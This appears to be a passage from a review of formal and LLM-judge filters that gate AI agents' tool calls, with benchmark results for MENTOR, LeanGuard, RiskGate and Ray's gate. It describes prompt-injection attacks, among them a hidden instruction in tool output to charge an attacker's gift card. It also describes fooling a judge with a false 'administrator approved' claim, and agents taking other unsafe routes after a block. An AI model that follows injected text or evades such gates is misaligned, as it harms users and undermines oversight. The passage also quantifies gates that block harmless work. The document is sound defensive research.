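| Llama 3.1 (8B) | AgentOrca, bank | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | AgentOrca, healthcare | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | AgentOrca, bank | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | MANTRA, airline | 34% | 61% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MANTRA, airline | 55% | 64% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MANTRA, retail | 23% | 26% | – |

Much of the gain from a filter can come from making the agent's results more consistent. On the airline tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 67 per cent of single runs with or without the filter, but with it the successes were concentrated on fewer tasks, which the model solved every time. MENTOR usually did better than the other filters, but with Qwen3.6 on one set of MANTRA tasks, AgentSpec succeeded in 84 per cent of single runs and MENTOR in 79 per cent.

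These scores combine compliance with completion, so they do not give a violation rate. A third benchmark allows a partial count of violations. Its patient-registration tasks require the agent to look up details such as insurance status and then register the patient with the results. The scoring program does not check the arguments of calls, so it can count a run as successful even when the registered details do not match the lookups. Such mismatches occurred in 68 per cent of the successful runs by unfiltered Qwen3 and 48 per cent of those by unfiltered Llama 3.1, but in none of those with MENTOR's written advice.

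The researchers used a $100-a-month Claude subscription for the translation. While the agent works, another language model, the labeller, turns requests and free-text replies into facts the rules can use. Labelling cost at most 1.24 cents per MANTRA task. With the token version, Llama 3.1 took about four times as long per call on three of the four sets of MANTRA tasks, although Anand and colleagues call the added delay negligible. Agents also made more calls. On the retail tasks, Qwen3 proposed an average of 12.4 per task with the token version and 3.7 without a filter.

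### A policy with a machine-checked proof

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the policy in Lean, a language for programs and computer-checkable proofs. Their filter allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds and no prohibition applies. If a rule needs a fact that is missing or malformed, the filter refuses the call.

LeanGuard's rules can refer to earlier events. For example, before the agent changes an order, it must have read the order's status, and the customer must have confirmed that exact change. LeanGuard takes these facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, so text in the conversation cannot supply them. In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the charge because the customer has not confirmed it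 and the card is not on the customer's account.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the filter admits a call only if the call satisfies the policy as defined in temporal logic. Lean checks the proof when it compiles the policy, so the filter needs no separate proof for each call. The proof rules out errors in the decision program, but it does not show that the policy matches the company's manual or that the database is correct.

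The LeanGuard experiments used τ²-bench, in which simulated customers ask for help with retail orders, flights and phone service. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. The policies contained 45 rules for 43 tools and were written in 583 lines of Lean.

| Measure | No filter | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed data | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
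| Runs in which a judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the filter executes only calls that the policy allows. The 33 forbidden calls are a minimum, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. The judge's figures are approximate, because the judge was a language model that also took part as an agent and sometimes overlooked facts available to the filter.

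Feedback names the broken rule and gives a hint. With feedback, the average fall in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance, but completion of the retail tasks fell more, from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent.

A second benchmark, DTap, tests whether malicious instructions can make an agent do harm. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The agents had permission only to read data, so the filter blocked legitimate changes too. On the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the agents completed as many harmless tasks as before, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. In the attacks that still succeeded across the benchmark, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false bill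 amount, which a filter on tool calls cannot stop.

Lean can also search for an admissible version of a refused call. Wrong arguments caused 252 refusals, and for 88 of them the search found a replacement and proved it admissible, usually within a few milliseconds. The researchers ran this search after the tests, so the agents never received the replacements.

### Which later violations the filters anticipate

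MENTOR's template marks a tool as unsafe if using it would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a manual requires an agent to photograph a returned item before closing the case, and forbids photographs after the item has gone to the warehouse. Sending an unphotographed item to the warehouse breaks neither rule, but the agent could not then close the case without breaking one, so MENTOR would block the call.

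If the manual omitted the second rule because any employee could see that the item was gone, MENTOR would probably let the agent send the item away. It builds its game from the written rules, without a separate model of what the tools do to the world, so its look-ahead finds conflicts between duties and prohibitions only if the translated rules describe them.

The argument check applies only to the current call. If a trip has a budget of $1,000, a $950 flight is within the limit but may leave too little for the hotel the agent also has to book. The shopping agent in the previous section had a similar problem when it removed cheap items from the cart.

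MENTOR also limits how long it enforces a duty. In the MANTRA tests, it stopped blocking "done" after 25 calls, so an agent that kept failing to make a booking could then end the task with the duty unfulfilled.

LeanGuard decides whether to allow a call based on the call itself, the current data and past events, without looking ahead. For example, one retail rule allows only one exchange per order. If the agent exchanges a pair of shoes before asking whether the customer wants to exchange anything else, LeanGuard allows the call, and the customer can no longer exchange a shirt from the same order. The Lean policy does not include the benchmark's requirement to collect all the items first.

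The second exchange would break the Lean policy, but LeanGuard can always refuse it. As with Ray's gate, checking one call at a time is enough if refusing a call never breaks a rule. In the example, the customer loses an exchange because LeanGuard does not look ahead, but the agent does not violate the formal policy. A manual may also impose duties, such as archiving a security report after installing a program. LeanGuard does not check before the installation whether the agent will still be able to archive the report.

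*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) applies viability theory directly to software agents. Its system, RiskGate, allows an action if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds its estimated unobserved risk by a set margin. The risk estimate covers changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups of people, and suspicious sequences of actions. For example, five transfers of $4,800 in a row to the same account may be an attempt to avoid a reporting limit, even though a single transfer of that size is ordinary. RiskGate combines its estimates into an index from −1 to 1 and extrapolates the trend to predict when the agent will leave the safe region.

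Marín and Chaudhary prove that RiskGate always has an admissible response, but they do so by counting stopping the agent as admissible in every state. Their proof therefore needs the same safe-stop assumption as Baheri and Wei's certificates. The paper reports no quantitative evaluation, so nobody yet knows how early or reliably the index would warn of a violation.

### Rules that need a fallible judge

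Ray studies a gate that relies on a language model's judgment to enforce rules such as the ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. The model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless actions.

Let p₁(x) be the probability that the gate observes x when a proposed action is a violation, and p₀(x) the probability when it is harmless. For a fixed stream of proposals, blocking the actions with the highest ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) gives the fewest false blocks for any chosen miss rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Improving on this trade-off requires information beyond x.

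Ray used 23 judges to score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to take over an agent. Users had written 97 of the instructions and attackers 35. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, had a miss rate of 1 per cent when its threshold was set for at most 10 per cent misses, but it blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

With a target of 5 per cent, the thresholds for all 23 judges blocked everything. This was partly because Ray set each threshold using half of the data, which contained only 17 or 18 attacks, too few to support such a low target. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, where the violations were easier to recognise, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4 per cent of violations and blocked only 3 per cent of harmless calls. The share of harmless calls blocked at a given level of safety therefore depends heavily on the rule and the data.

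An attacker can also write text aimed at the judge. Adding a short claim that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

MENTOR also depends on a fallible model, the labeller that supplies facts to its formal rules. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the share of one set of MANTRA tasks that Qwen3 solved every time in three runs was 80 per cent. With five open models that had no special training in labelling, the share was between 2 and 7 per cent. A small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised it to 68 per cent. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeller made little difference.

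### What agents do after a block

A judge's scores on recorded actions do not show what the agent will do when the gate blocks one. Ray illustrates this with two agents that behave identically when no action is blocked. Each makes a first proposal that may be harmful, then a harmless second one if the gate allows the first. If the gate blocks the first, one agent continues harmlessly and the other may propose a new violation.

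Suppose the judge's scores carry no information, and each agent's first proposal is harmful half of the time, as is the second agent's proposal after a block. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first agent once and the second agent twice. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless proposals per run with the first agent and 1.0 with the second. Data from unfiltered runs could not reveal this difference, however many runs were collected.

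Ray therefore reran AgentDojo with a gate, using a 7-billion-parameter agent and 949 runs per condition. The two judges had different thresholds, so the results do not show which judge size is better.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The 3B judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. On one group of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but this judge still reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

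Ray also paired 389 gated runs with ungated runs of the same task and attack. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate to blocks that changed what the agent did next. Chance may explain some of them, because the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated the ungated runs.

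Gemma-2-9B was one of the better models at judging recorded instructions, but none of the thresholds Ray tried with it significantly reduced successful attacks on a working agent. On the banking tasks, it blocked up to 35 per cent of calls, and successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents repeated the same forbidden call 30 per cent of the time after a bare refusal, compared with 22 per cent when they received feedback. With feedback, the number of refused actions that agents later carried out lawfully rose from 34 to 48.

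*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a filter blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. LeanGuard reduced task completion only slightly, which suggests that such poor results are not inevitable, though the two studies used different agents and rules.

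### Errors in translating the rules

A filter can enforce a formal rule perfectly and still allow what the manual forbids if the rule mistranslates the manual. A review by Dantas and colleagues cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations had the right meaning. The models translated into a language for describing planning problems, not temporal logic, and the review covers studies only up to May 2026, so newer models may do better on manuals.

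Anand and colleagues do not report how many of MENTOR's rules were wrong, but compliance fell when weaker models wrote them. Their translation loop can also miss an error if the model that writes the rules and the one that labels the examples misread a sentence in the same way, because the program that compares them then finds no disagreement.

For LeanGuard, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. In tests, the judge considered 182 admitted calls to be violations, and 69 of these concerned behaviour that the Lean policy had no rule for. Some of the gaps were real omissions, such as the lack of a limit on transferring customers to a human too early. Others were matters that the original manual did not regulate either, such as the order in which the agent handled a customer's requests.

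Rules can also be too strict. Two of the Lean rules went further than the benchmark's manual, and they alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped. A compiled rule repeats such an error in every run, so testers can reproduce and correct it. A judge's errors are harder to track down because they can vary between runs. On the business-class task, for example, DynaGuard blocked the first forbidden request in 12 runs and allowed it in two others.
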